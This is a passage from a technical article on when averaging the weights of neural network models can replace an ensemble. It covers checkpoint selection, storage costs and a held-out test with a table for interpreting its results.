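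Averaging within a run also made it easier to choose a checkpoint. On TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between checkpoints' validation accuracy and their accuracy at an unseen location. This correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, rose from 0.21 without averaging to 0.90 with it for one location, and from 0.03 to 0.52 for another. Their method also needs fewer validation runs than the earlier one by Cha and co-workers, which checks validation performance two to six times as often as usual to decide which checkpoints to average.

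Averaging can also reduce storage and computation when the members fall into several basins. If five of the eight 70-billion-weight models average well with one another and the other three form a second group, an ensemble of the two group averages takes 280 GB and two forward passes per input.

### A check on held-out data

Anyone who has the members can test whether their average can replace their ensemble. The test needs labelled data that played no part in training or in choosing the members:

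1. Run every member on the data and store its logits. Compute the mean of the members' losses and the loss of the ensemble.
2. Average the weights, recompute any batch normalization statistics on training data, and run the averaged network on the same held-out data.
3. Rescale the logits of the averaged network and of the ensemble, each by its own temperature, and compare their losses again. Choose the temperatures on a separate part of the data.
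4. Count how often the averaged network and the ensemble choose the same label, and how often each member and the ensemble do.

For eight members, this takes nine passes over the data. The comparison between members and ensemble in the last step is the baseline. If the averaged network agrees with the ensemble no more often than a typical member does, it is not standing in for the ensemble.

| Averaged network's loss | Agreement with the ensemble | What it implies |
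|---|---|---|
| Well above the members' mean | Usually low | A loss barrier. Drop members, regroup them or distill the ensemble. |
| Close to the ensemble's, and below the members' mean | Well above the baseline | The average can replace the ensemble's predictions. |
| Below the members' mean but above the ensemble's | Any | A usable network that loses part of the gain. Weigh the loss against the extra passes. |
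| Below the ensemble's | Near the baseline | A better predictor on these data, but not an approximation of the ensemble. |
| About equal to the members' mean and to the ensemble's | High for every member | The members are too alike for either method to help. |

If the first row applies, the next step is to find which members are responsible. Eight members form 28 pairs, so testing the midpoint of each pair takes 28 more passes. Measuring the barrier properly, with nine points along the line between each pair, takes 252. Even if every pair averages well, the average of all eight still needs its own test.

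If the averaged network and the ensemble choose the same label for 95% of the examples, their accuracies differ by at most five points, because only the remaining 5% can contribute to the difference. On 10,000 examples, the standard error of the measured difference is then at most about 0.22 points, so a gap of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance.

The ranking of weight averaging and ensembling can change on unfamiliar data, as it did in *Model soups*, so the test should include data like those the system will receive in use. If the system uses disagreement between ensemble members to flag doubtful inputs, the averaged network cannot replace the ensemble even if their predictions match perfectly, because a single network has no members to compare.
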